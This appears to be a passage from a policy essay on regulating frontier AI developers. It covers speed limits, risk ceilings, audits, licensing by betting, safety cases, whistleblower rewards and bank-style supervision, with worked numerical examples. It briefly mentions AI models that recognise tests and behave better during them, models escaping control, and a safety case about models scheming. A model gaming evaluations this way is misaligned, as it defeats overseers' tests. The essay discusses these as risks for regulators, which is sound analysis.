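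A sequel, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), adds the possibility that people learn about a technology simply by waiting, as when a side effect takes years to appear. The best guarantee then comes from a speed limit, which caps how far development may have gone by each date. A firm that develops the technology more slowly than the limit allows does so because it sees value in waiting for news, and a more cautious society would see at least as much value in waiting. The result still holds if researchers can also use the extra time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also think the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because people have since learned a great deal from scaling without it causing significant harm.

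### Prices, quantities and slow adoption

The choice between taxes and limits is an old one in economics. In 1974 Martin Weitzman compared them for a regulator who is unsure how much it costs firms to cut back on something harmful, such as pollution. A tax fixes what firms pay for each extra unit and lets the amount of pollution vary, whereas a limit fixes the amount and lets the cost vary. Let b be the rate at which each extra unit becomes more harmful, c the rate at which each further cut becomes more expensive, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about cost. In the simplest case, the average advantage of the tax is

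σ²(c − b) / 2c²

The limit is therefore better when b is larger than c. For example, a limit is better than a tax for a poison that is harmless in small doses and deadly in large ones, because a small error in the tax could let the dose go too high.

Weitzman's regulator knows how large her errors tend to be and cares about the average result. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator has no probabilities for what the firm will learn, and she can combine taxes and limits in almost any way. But their case for limits does not rest entirely on maximin. They also find that if a regulator spreads her probabilities widely enough over what firms might learn and want, the best average result still requires a hard limit when the technology can go very far.

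What a fixed limit guarantees depends on which quantity the law limits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies Weitzman's contrast to frontier AI, where the main unknown is how much safety research reduces the danger. A ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe fixes the danger, but the length of the delay then depends on how well the research works. Rules on how a company divides its computing power instead fix the dates and let the danger vary.

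Gan illustrates this with a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The ceiling causes a 25-month delay if safety research is half as productive as the scenario assumes, and a 52-month delay if it is a quarter as productive.

A government worried about foreign rivals might want to promise both a ceiling on risk and a delay of at most a year. Without further safety research, the most advanced model in the scenario would carry about 57 times the risk the ceiling allows. Closing that gap would take 17.2 of the 30 available months, even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety. The government therefore cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

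The ceiling also allows more risk over time than it may seem to. A monthly limit of just under 5 per cent would, on its own, permit a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe over 30 months. The policies Gan simulates carry far less risk, 8 per cent in one case, but only because they stay well below the ceiling for most of the period.

In 2024, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reached a related conclusion about adopting new technology. In their model, a technology speeds up growth in many industries but may be dangerous, and society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt it gradually, and usually faster as confidence in its safety grows. If the possible damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because it could do more damage. Firms adopt too quickly because they do not bear all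 the damage. Keeping the technology out of the riskiest industries until a set date can improve on leaving firms alone.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that everyone learns the same things at the same time, so their argument for going slowly would hold even if every developer published everything it knew. Koh and Sanguanmoo add a reason for a hard limit: a firm with private knowledge may continue development on the basis of weak evidence.

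### The regulator's judgment and motives

This supports conservative oversight only if the regulator can choose a sensible limit. In the second example, the right limit depends heavily on the starting probability of safety. It is zero steps at 0.5, two at 0.8 and 12 at 0.95. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that forecasters disagree enormously about the extreme risks of AI. The 75th percentile estimate is about 100 times higher than the 25th. So two regulators could both apply the theorem correctly and set very different limits.

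The theorem also assumes that the regulator wants what society wants. It allows for a firm of any degree of recklessness, but assumes that nobody bribes, flatters or frightens the official who sets the quota. Scholars of robust political economy warn against being pessimistic about firms but not regulators. A captured regulator might set the limit at 13 steps, as the firm would prefer, and turn an expected gain of 7 into a loss of 169. An official who feared blame for any accident might set it at zero and forgo that gain. On these invented figures, a limit that is too lax does far more harm than one that is too strict, but the opposite would be true of a technology that was very probably safe.

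A fixed limit may still be harder to corrupt than a system of individual licences. Companies can lobby over the number, but only while the legislature is debating it in public. After that, officials have few chances to favour a particular company. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not model any of this. They say that their result concerns the type of rule, and that policymakers may set the limits too strictly or too loosely.

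Experience with regulatory sandboxes gives some reason to worry about officials' motives. A sandbox lets selected firms try new products under lighter rules, usually with a cap on time or customers. More than 50 jurisdictions had one for financial technology by 2020. Koh and Sanguanmoo regard sandboxes as a rough real-world version of their quota. One study they cite found that the British sandbox helped new firms raise 15 per cent more capital. But Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds that the evidence shows benefits for the participating firms but not whether their innovations helped anybody else.

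Allen also observes that regulators became cheerleaders for the firms they had admitted. Koh and Sanguanmoo interpret this support as a hidden subsidy that, like the subsidy for the second step in the example, makes firms slower to respond to bad news. A quota that applied equally to every developer would give officials less opportunity to favour particular firms, because they would not choose who took part.

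### What would the limit measure?

In the model, the regulator always sees how far development has gone. Real AI development has no agreed measure of progress, so the law would have to use something else. Gan lists what a regulator would need to observe under several proposed rules, some of which resemble fixed limits.

| Rule | What the law fixes | What the regulator has to observe |
|---|---|---|
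| Minimum computing shares | The shares that go to customers and to safety research | How the company classifies its computing, and the safety research it publishes |
| Pause | No computing for training or improving models | That no computing serves those purposes |
| Delayed research models | How old a model must be before researchers use it to build new ones | Which model the researchers use |
| Risk ceiling | The chance of catastrophe each month | The danger itself, as outside assessors judge it |

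The ceiling is closest to what the public cares about but the hardest to measure. Computing power is much easier to measure, and Gan accepts that a regulator can detect it and tell whether it is being used for training or for serving customers. It is harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and a company could relabel one as the other. Gan's calculations assume perfect measurement and enforcement.

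Computing power is also only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is, and it becomes less accurate over time. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* lists several ways to improve AI without more or better chips, including better training algorithms, improvements after training and synthetic data. Developers can also give a finished model more computing power while it works on a problem, which a cap on training would not limit.

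Suppose each step in the second example doubles effective computing power, and better software each year doubles what a company gets from the same chips. These rates are invented. A legal cap that allows two steps today would allow three next year and five after three years. Society's expected gain would fall from 7 to 6 in the first year and to 2 in the second, then become a loss of 5 in the third, even if everyone obeyed the law. Parliament could lower the cap each year, but someone would have to estimate how fast software was improving, and the developers would know most about that.

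A cap on several measures might stay effective for longer than a cap on one. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result extends to a technology with several dimensions, at least when the regulator does not learn during development. The law could then limit a combination of training, later improvement and computing power in use. But each extra measure gives the regulator more to check and the company more to dispute.

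Stopping at a limit may also be less safe than the theorem implies. In the main version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the harm depends on how far the firm goes, not on how long it stays there. Gan treats a model in use as a continuing danger because every month it has another chance to escape control. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum computing shares that slowed development would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer with each dangerous model. Under ten other sets of assumptions about safety research, the same shares lower the probability by 15 to 71 points. Slowing down therefore protects people mainly when somebody uses the time to make the models safer.

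The model also leaves out concealment, since the theorem assumes that the regulator always notices when the infinite charge applies. A quota removes much of a company's reason to lie about an AI system's safety but gives it a reason to lie about the system's size. For instance, the company could split a training run between data centres so that each part looked small.

In practice a fine, like damages, is finite and deters less if the firm may escape it. In the second example, the firm gains 35 by going 11 steps past the legal limit to its own stopping point. If the regulator discovers one violation in ten, deterring the firm takes a fine above 350, about 25 times what the firm expects to earn by obeying the law.

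## Can rules make dishonest firms reveal themselves?

A firm that hides a bad test result, or secretly passes a fixed limit, can compare what it gains with what it expects to lose. Let G be its gain from concealment, F the fine, and p the chance that the regulator discovers the concealment and makes the fine stick. Concealment does not pay if

p × F ≥ G

Suppose hiding the result lets a developer launch a model on time, and launching on time is worth $50 million to it. If the law allows a fine of at most $1 million, no rate of inspection will deter the firm, because even certain punishment would cost it only a fiftieth of its gain. If the maximum fine is $600 million, about an 8.3 per cent chance of having to pay it is enough to deter the firm.

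The chance that a firm is fined for hiding a result is the product of the chances that the agency inspects the model, finds the result and wins in court. If an agency inspects one model in four, finds the hidden result in half of those inspections and wins two-thirds of its court cases, that chance is about 8.3 per cent. A fine just large enough to deter at that level no longer deters if the inspectors become slightly less skilful.

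An average inspection rate also means little if the firm can predict the visits. An agency that inspects in one random month each year has an 8.3 per cent chance of arriving in any given month. If it always comes in January, a firm can run an undeclared model from February to December and switch it off before the inspectors arrive. Volkswagen's software exploited the same kind of predictability in the official emissions test.

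A regulator can make better use of random audits by checking some kinds of report more often than others. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models a regulator who can do this and who combines costly audits with penalties. An AI developer rarely has a reason to exaggerate how dangerous its model is, so inspectors can concentrate on the reassuring reports. Suppose an agency can audit only one in every 15 models. If it chooses among all 15 at random, each developer has a 6.7 per cent chance of being audited, which is too low to deter in the example. If three of the 15 developers admit a danger, choosing among the other 12 raises the chance to 8.3 per cent.

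None of this helps if the regulator has no chance of detecting the lie. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves, for insurance contracts, that no finite penalty can deter a false report that is both profitable and undetectable. The insurer can then improve its checks, remove the false report from the available options, or tolerate the lying. A hard quota resembles the second approach because it doesn't require the firm to report how safe its model is.

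### When a fine makes ignorance attractive

A heavy fine for concealment can also discourage a firm from looking for problems. Suppose the managers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a test will reveal a dangerous ability, and that reporting it would cost them a launch worth $50 million. Testing honestly then has an expected cost of $10 million, plus the cost of the test itself. If the firm never runs the test, it avoids both costs and has nothing to conceal. Raising the fine from $600 million to $6 billion makes lying less attractive but doesn't reduce the $10 million the firm expects to save by not testing.

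A duty to test removes most of the advantage of ignorance. The regulator can check fairly easily whether a firm ran a test, so a fine somewhat above $10 million would be enough to deter skipping it if punishment were almost certain. It is much harder to check whether the staff tried hard. The regulator can also reduce the cost of reporting bad news, for instance by promising a quick retest once the firm has repaired the model. If that cost fell from $50 million to $20 million, the expected cost of looking for problems would fall to $4 million.

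### A fee that only compliant firms want to pay

A regulator who cannot trust what firms say may still learn something from what they choose. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, designed a market in which firms with compliant models want to take part and the others prefer to stay out. It works as follows:

1. The regulator announces an entry fee, C, and a menu of licences. Each licence sets how much the provider may earn for each possible set of test results, up to a cap, R.
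2. The provider, which knows how its model behaves, either pays the fee and picks a licence or stays out.
3. The regulator tests the model on a limited sample of questions, without seeing its inner workings.
4. The provider earns whatever its licence allows for those results.

The menu succeeds if every compliant provider can find a licence worth more than the fee on average, and no other provider can.

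The simplest licence pays a provider R if its model passes a test and nothing if it fails. Suppose the fee is $15 million and R is set at the cap of $100 million. If the test wrongly passes 10 per cent of bad models, a provider that knows its model is bad expects to earn $10 million, less than the fee, and stays out. If the test wrongly passes 20 per cent, the same provider expects $20 million and enters, and a fifth of the bad models reach the public. A stricter test can deter these providers, but if good models pass less than 15 per cent of the time, their providers stay out too. This happened in a simulation by Singh and colleagues that used the same ratio of fee to cap.

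The fee also deters developers from submitting bad models repeatedly until one passes. If a test is free and wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad models, a developer can submit 20 bad versions and expect one to get through. A fee for every submission makes each such attempt lose money on average.

The regulator benefits from the firm's private knowledge without asking for it, but only if the firm knows whether its model is dangerous. A developer that sincerely believes its dangerous model is safe will pay the fee, leaving only the test to protect the public. The fee for a frontier model would also have to be very large. If a licence is worth $10 billion and the test wrongly passes 1 per cent of bad models, the fee must be at least $100 million, which a small but careful developer might be unable to raise.

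### Why the prohibited models must form a credal set

Singh and colleagues prove that perfect separation is possible only for some kinds of rule. A model's behaviour on a test is a probability distribution, the chance of each possible result. The law divides these distributions into compliant and non-compliant ones. A menu that separates the two groups perfectly exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a credal set, meaning one that is closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, so a model exactly at the limit counts as non-compliant. In a convex set, any random mixture of two members is also a member.

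Many sensible laws fail the second condition. Suppose a law requires a model to refuse more than 85 per cent of dangerous questions about biology and more than 85 per cent of those about hacking. A company has two models that each break this law, and it sends each question to one of them at random.

| | Biology questions refused | Hacking questions refused | Meets the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 81% | No |
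| Model B | 81% | 99% | No |
| Half A, half B | 90% | 90% | Yes |

The mixture complies with the law, although the company has not improved either model. An outside tester would get the same results from it as from a single model that refuses 90 per cent of both kinds of question.

Any licence is worth to the mixture the average of what it is worth to A and to B. If it is worth more than the fee to the mixture, it must also be worth more than the fee to at least one of A and B. A menu therefore cannot keep out both A and B, which break the law, without also turning away the mixture and the honest 90 per cent model.

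A regulator in this position can widen the prohibited set until it is convex. In the example, a provider would then need an average refusal rate above 92.5 per cent across the two subjects. A perfect score in one subject and 85 per cent in the other gives exactly that average, so any model above it satisfies both parts of the law. The rule would exclude the honest model with 90 per cent in both subjects but admit one with 95 per cent in both. Requiring an average of only 85 per cent would be too lax, because Model A would pass despite its weakness on hacking.

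For severe dangers, the wider prohibition is better. Like a cautious fixed limit, it blocks some models that meet the law, but it prevents any firm from profiting by combining two dangerous models.

Singh and colleagues tested the problem with three prohibited distributions over three outcomes. Each gave two outcomes a probability of 0.35 and the other 0.30. A provider that mixed the three distributions equally produced each outcome a third of the time. A regulator who compared the results with each prohibited distribution separately licensed the provider, because the mixture resembled none of them, but a regulator who tested against all mixtures of the three did not.

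Another experiment used photographs of birds. In the training pictures, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by relying on the background. The regulator wanted to keep out models that used this shortcut. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the licence of a model trained to avoid the shortcut grew to the cap, while an ordinary model never earned back its fee. Nearly all of the difference came from hard pictures, such as waterbirds on land.

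### Betting on the test

One way to build such licences is to use testing by betting, a branch of statistics in which a claim gains support when someone who bets on it makes money. The provider uses its fee as a stake and bets part of that stake on each test question.

Suppose the law requires a model to refuse more than 90 per cent of dangerous questions. A provider might choose a bet that raises its stake by 5 per cent for every refusal and cuts it by 45 per cent for every dangerous answer. If its model refuses exactly 90 per cent, the provider breaks even on average. If the model refuses 80 per cent, the provider loses an average of 5 per cent of its stake per question, and if the model refuses 99 per cent, the provider gains an average of 4.5 per cent. If this last model refused 39 questions in a row, the provider would turn a fee of $15 million into a licence worth $100 million.

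In general, the licence after n questions is worth

min{C × (1 + λ₁(h₁ − τ)) × … × (1 + λₙ(hₙ − τ)), R}

where h is the score on each question, τ is the legal limit and λ is the size of the bet, which the provider chooses. Bolder bets pay off faster for good models. If the average score is no higher than τ, no choice of bets makes a profit on average.

The method needs many questions when the danger is rare. Suppose the law tolerates one dangerous answer in a million. Even the largest possible bet then increases the stake by only about a millionth per safe answer, so a million safe answers in a row would multiply it by about 2.7. A frontier regulator would have to test for more common warning signs instead and hope they predict the rare disaster.

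Singh and colleagues also assume that providers maximise expected profit. A bad model cannot make a profit on average under their arrangement, but its owner can still release it. A founder who believes that humanity's future depends on winning the race might pay the fee and accept the loss. For the most dangerous abilities, the law would therefore need to ban any model that fails the test, whatever fee the company has paid.

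### What if the firm controls the test data?

The betting result requires an honest sample of how the model behaves. If the company in the bird experiment had supplied the pictures, it could have chosen ones so easy that the regulator could not have told the two models apart.

*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) examines a related weakness in audits that test a system on the mixture of situations the company declares the system will meet. Suppose a system fails 1 per cent of the time in ordinary cases and 20 per cent in difficult ones. If half of its real work is difficult, the true failure rate is 10.5 per cent. By declaring that only a tenth is difficult, the company lowers the measured rate to 2.9 per cent without changing the system.

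The proposed remedy is a penalty that rises with the square of the difference between the system's declared and actual use. If the penalty rate is 100 times the value of certification, a company with two kinds of case cannot gain by misstating the share of each by more than about 7 percentage points. In the example, it could then understate its failure rate by only about 1.3 percentage points. But someone has to observe the actual use, which happens after the audit, and for an internal model only the developer has records of it.

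Substituting a different model is a worse problem. Suppose a developer's real model refuses 80 per cent of dangerous questions, but the developer sends the regulator a more cautious version that refuses 99 per cent. The developer will then collect the full payout on its bets. Volkswagen would have won nearly every bet on how its diesel cars performed in the official laboratory. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them has the same effect, even if its developer is honest.

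The mechanism therefore doesn't require firms to report honestly, but it still depends on genuine evidence. Before using it, a regulator would need to choose the questions, keep them secret and confirm that the model it tests is the one that customers or staff will use.

### Safety cases and the meaning of silence

A regulator can ask the developer to prove that a model is safe instead of designing its own test. The developer does this in a safety case, a document that uses evidence to argue step by step that the model is safe enough for a particular use. The reviewer assumes that the model is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives an example in which the developer has to show that the yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 people is below one in ten million. The developer could argue that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event,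 or that safeguards would stop the model from using them. Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and petrochemicals after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, but there is little direct evidence of how well they work.

When the developer bears the burden of proof, a regulator can count its silence against it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how this kind of inference can force sellers to disclose what they know. If sellers can withhold facts but cannot falsify them, those with the best results publish them to stand out. Buyers then think less of everyone who stays silent, so the next best publish too, and eventually silence suggests the worst. A reviewer can apply the same logic to AI by treating every missing test as a failed one.

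The argument works only if the reviewer knows which results should exist. A developer that ran a test ten times and submitted only the best run does not appear to be withholding anything. A developer that never ran the test can truthfully say it has no result, so the reviewer must be willing to reject its case for that reason alone.

Google DeepMind's experience shows how much depends on the reviewer. The company published a safety case arguing that one of its models could not scheme (secretly pursue its own aims) in a way that could cause severe harm inside Google. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found important gaps, which they attributed more to the state of the field than to failings specific to the company. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports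 that the case also relied on human oversight, so it did not really show that the model was incapable of causing harm.

DeepMind's own authors had identified some of the unresolved doubts, which helped the reviewers, but a firm acting in bad faith would have left those doubts out. A safety case depends more on the developer's honesty than a fixed test does, because the developer chooses the argument and supplies most of the evidence. Reviewers can rely less on the developer by repeating some of the experiments. A written case also commits the firm to specific claims, which makes a lie easier to prove later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges that it is unclear whether firms determined to evade the law would find safety cases or specific rules easier to game.

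### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An outside auditor can check the developer's evidence, but may have its own reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditing company has four large clients and one provides 40 per cent of its income. A harsh report might lose that client for good, and the other three would notice. The auditor can keep its clients happy without lying, by accepting the tests a client suggests or describing a serious problem as minor.

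The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied auditors who measured pollution for the plants that hired them. Under the usual arrangement, the auditors reported that about 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that about 59 per cent did. For a second group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

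A frontier AI law could copy all of this. Developers would still pay for the audits through a levy, but would have no say in who audited them. Repeating the measurements would be harder than it is at a chimney, because a second auditor would depend more on the owner's cooperation to examine an internal AI model. The law would have to guarantee both auditors access to the same version of the model.

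*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that independent audits separate safety judgments from commercial pressure, and that developers who expect an audit may invest in safeguards earlier. It reports that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outsiders notice things developers miss, but the testers were public bodies that do not depend on developers for fees, and the companies cooperated. An independent auditor can draw honest conclusions from what it sees, but it still needs a way to know whether it has seen everything.

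### Paying employees to speak

Rewards for whistleblowers can work even when a firm's managers are dishonest, because one employee with the evidence is enough. That employee may be acting out of conscience, anger or greed.

Suppose 20 people know that a developer has hidden a test result, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰). If a report leads to punishment, that is more than twice the chance needed with a $600 million fine in the earlier example, and nine people would be just enough. A firm planning to conceal something therefore has a reason to tell as few people as possible, which makes the concealment slower and more awkward. This protection may weaken as AI systems do more of the testing and fewer employees see the results.

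The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. A $600 million fine would bring an award of $60 million to $180 million, enough to outweigh a lost career for almost anyone. But $100,000, a tenth of a $1 million fine, would not tempt a senior AI researcher, so low fines weaken whistleblowing as well as deterrence. In a 2010 study of fraud at large American companies, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of cases in health care, where the law often rewards them, and 14 per cent in other industries.

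Those frauds broke the law, but a reward tied to fines offers nothing to an employee who discovers a danger that no rule covers. This is a particular problem under minimal oversight. An employee might also let a small violation grow before reporting it, or bring a weak accusation in the hope of a settlement. Paying more for early reports and nothing for claims without evidence would limit both problems. Rewards could also damage trust between colleagues and make teams less willing to discuss doubts in writing. In a company that conceals little, this harm might outweigh the benefit of the rewards.

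### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, propose that governments require AI companies to hire a licensed private regulator. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and private regulators would compete to find cheap and effective ways of achieving them. A company could choose its regulator and switch to another. Unlike Dean Ball's voluntary scheme of private certifiers, the proposal would not let companies opt out or give them protection from lawsuits in return for taking part.

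One example for frontier AI concerns biological weapons. The government would license companies to test whether models can be made to give dangerous help, and every frontier developer would have to hire one by a set date. An expert group would decide whether each licensed company's methods justified high confidence that a model could not be misused in this way. A testing company whose methods fell short could lose its licence.

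The main risk is that private regulators will win customers by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies, which faced no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, whose flaws went uncorrected while the US aviation regulator lacked the money to supervise Boeing properly. Their proposal relies on governments to check results and revoke licences, and they suggest that rival regulators would have a reason to expose one another's cheating.

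This would be hard to try in frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark say that two or three developers would be too few to support a competitive market, and the frontier has only a handful. A government might find it easier to watch ten private regulators than 1,000 companies, but not if there are fewer developers than regulators. It would also be harder to compare the regulators' records. Car accidents happen often enough to make such comparisons possible, but if nobody has yet used a model to make a biological weapon, careless and careful regulators will have equally good records on that risk.

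### How should a government pay private regulators?

Hadfield and Clark first published the idea in 2019. Bova, Di Stefano and Han simulated an early version in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) to find what payments would keep private regulators alert. In their model, each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection tools. Those that invest catch 60 per cent of unsafe companies, and the others catch none. AI companies see the regulator's choice before deciding whether to take precautions. Over time, regulators and companies copy whatever has been most profitable.

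A bounty pays the regulator only for catching an unsafe company. Under what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, the government pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that miss unsafe behaviour. The table shows a regulator's profit if good tools cost 1, the payment is 1.2, and companies behave safely only when they face a regulator with good tools.

| | Bounty | Vigilant incentive |
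|---|---|---|
| Regulator buys good tools, so companies behave safely | −1 | 0.2 |
| Regulator buys none, so companies behave unsafely | 0 | 0 |

Under the bounty, good tools deter companies from unsafe behaviour, so the regulator has nobody to catch and no income. In the simulation, regulators stopped investing and companies went back to taking risks. With the vigilant incentive, many regulators kept investing, though some lapsed. A single government regulator with the same 60 per cent detection rate deterred more unsafe behaviour, but it also slowed companies where the risks were low enough that society would have preferred them to go ahead.

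The simulation used 50 companies and 50 regulators, far more than there are at the frontier. It also assumed that the government always finds out when a regulator has missed something. If the government instead discovers only a proportion d of these failures, a lazy regulator with a payment of 1.2 expects to keep 1.2 × (1 − d), and good tools are worth buying only if d is above 83 per cent. A payment of 5 would lower that threshold to 20 per cent, but in the simulation generous payments led regulators to police companies that were better left alone.

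The same calculation applies to the private regulator as to a dishonest developer. The chance of discovery times the money at stake has to exceed what the regulator saves by not looking. A government that hires private regulators because it cannot see inside AI companies must still learn independently what those companies did.

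## What does an activist regulator gain, and what if it is ignorant or captured?

A government can learn most about an AI company by sending in its own officials, with a legal right to read documents and question staff. Regulators call this supervision and have used it on banks for a century. Under activist oversight, officials could also refuse a developer permission to train or release a model. Both powers are valuable if the officials are competent and honest, but can do harm otherwise.

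### Information and discretion

Wills writes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that supervision has two elements. Supervisors can obtain non-public information without opening a formal investigation, for instance by sitting in on meetings or interviewing employees at any level. They can also use judgment in how they act on that information, with responses ranging from informal advice to an order delaying a product. Neither element is much use without the other, because supervisors need judgment to choose which files to demand and need to know what a company is launching to decide whether to stop it.

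Wills proposes that the law prohibit certain frontier AI activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would report regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors would follow up on anything that worried them. At first they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, order changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. They would also learn about abilities that a company had discovered but not announced, and could watch how its staff used internal models.

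Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would allow supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The second is easy to accept if an epidemic is possible. The first is more doubtful, because a hard quota can also restrain a developer whose models officials do not understand, though only for dangers that grow with whatever the quota measures. The third depends on the officials. Wills concedes that they may defer to the companies, act arbitrarily or hold back useful products, and that their files would attract hackers.

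Some of this access may come without a law. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's and pointed to bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) reply in *Who Can Say No?* that the plan leaves out the independence and powers that make bank supervision work. A bank cannot stop its supervisors' pay when it dislikes their conclusions. The supervisors can escalate through known steps, from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately act, for example by freezing a product. An evaluator with only access and a right to publish can embarrass a developer but cannot halt a training run.

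### Why dedicated teams are harder to fool

Most regulators inspect on a schedule or when a company applies for something, but the biggest banks and nuclear power stations have officials assigned to them all the time. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies, and the companies sent it daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at the 54 US nuclear power plants.

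Such close attention makes sense only when accidents would be very harmful and there are few firms. Between three and six American companies work at the AI frontier. A team of 20 for each of six companies would total 120 people. At an assumed $500,000 per person, they would cost $60 million a year, or 6% of the cost of a single $1 billion training run.

A permanent team can ask questions that the company did not expect. Suppose a developer keeps records on 100 subjects, and officials have time to examine ten each quarter. If a standard form always asks about the same ten, the company can hide a bad result under any of the other 90. If the officials choose at random, they have a 10 per cent chance of examining the subject with the hidden result each quarter, and a 34 per cent chance over a year. They can improve their chances by following up on answers that seem odd. Economists at the Federal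 Reserve Bank of New York cite "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" as an example of a question bank supervisors ask. Two managers asked that question separately may give answers that do not match.

Continuous contact also helps supervisors oversee internal models, which can become much more capable without a launch to prompt an inspection. Both sides expect to deal with each other for years, which gives a company a reason not to lie, because supervisors who discover one lie will dig deeper every time afterwards.

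AI has no agreed measures of risk like those for banks and nuclear plants, so an AI supervisor would have less to compare the company's answers with. The supervisor would have to rely more on its own judgment, which would also be harder to check.

### How a veto produces evidence, and what delay costs

Drug regulators rely less on asking questions and more on making companies run experiments. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) study the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and similar agencies, and call this approach approval regulation. The regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Because it can refuse approval, it can also set requirements for how the company runs the tests. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a rich company wants to keep the regulator's good opinion for its next submissions.

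An invented example shows why a veto can lead to more testing. A model has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. Releasing it is worth 10 to society if safe and −100 if dangerous. Each test takes a month, always passes a safe model and catches half the dangerous models that reach it. Society loses 1 for each month that a safe model's release is delayed.

| Tests required | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Expected harm | Expected cost of delay | Society's expected result |
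|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 | 0 | −12 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 0.8 | −2.8 |
| 2 | 5% | 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 1.25 | 3.2 | 3.55 |
| 7 | 0.16% | 0.16 | 5.6 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.02 | 8 | −0.02 |

Four tests are best for society, but the developer bears only a fifth of the harm and, with a rival close behind, loses 3 for each month it waits. It expects to gain 4 by releasing the model at once and 3.6 by testing it once, so it runs no tests. If a regulator requires four tests of both developers, the developer may lose only 1 for each month it waits. It then expects to gain 4.55, more than the 4 it expected from releasing at once.

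A veto can also be wasteful. In the table, ten tests make a disaster very unlikely, but the delay eliminates the model's entire benefit. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the main burden of this kind of regulation comes from the experiments, not the regulator's decision. They take no position on whether drug approval is worth that burden.

They doubt that regulators should simply copy the drug approval system for frontier AI. A drug regulator knows which molecule it is approving and roughly what could go wrong, since doctors have studied problems such as liver damage for decades. But an AI developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval, and it is unclear when the developer should have to apply again. A drug that fails its trials can be kept off the market, but someone could steal a dangerous model that its developer never released. Approval might therefore have to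 come before training, when there is no model to test.

The arithmetic above also assumes that each test catches half of what the last one missed. If they all miss the same unforeseen ability, ten tests protect the public little better than one and take ten times as long. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators' stress tests of the American housing market did not include a severe enough fall in prices.

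A regulator with veto power loses much of its leverage once it grants approval. One study cited by Carpenter and Ezell followed drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they were required to do. This is discouraging for AI regulation because users discover many of a model's abilities after release.

A compulsory test without a veto is weaker still. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined an American proposal that would require a government centre to evaluate each frontier model before release but would not let it block the release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The institute concludes that the rule would bind developers only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. Industry could therefore weaken the rule without changing the law, by lobbying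 against the centre's budget.

### What officials still would not know

Even supervisors with unlimited access depend on the company to select what they see. Twenty supervisors cannot read everything that several thousand employees write, so they start from summaries the company prepared for itself or for them. Banks must keep business conversations on systems that supervisors can search, but two managers can still settle something in an unrecorded conversation.

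Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, adds that hiring experts would solve only part of the problem. Agencies struggle to recruit people who understand current AI systems. Those they do recruit will not know how a particular company uses its systems or weighs one risk against another, because much of this knowledge is local and unwritten. Dickinson takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek and concludes that courts should adapt general law to AI case by case.

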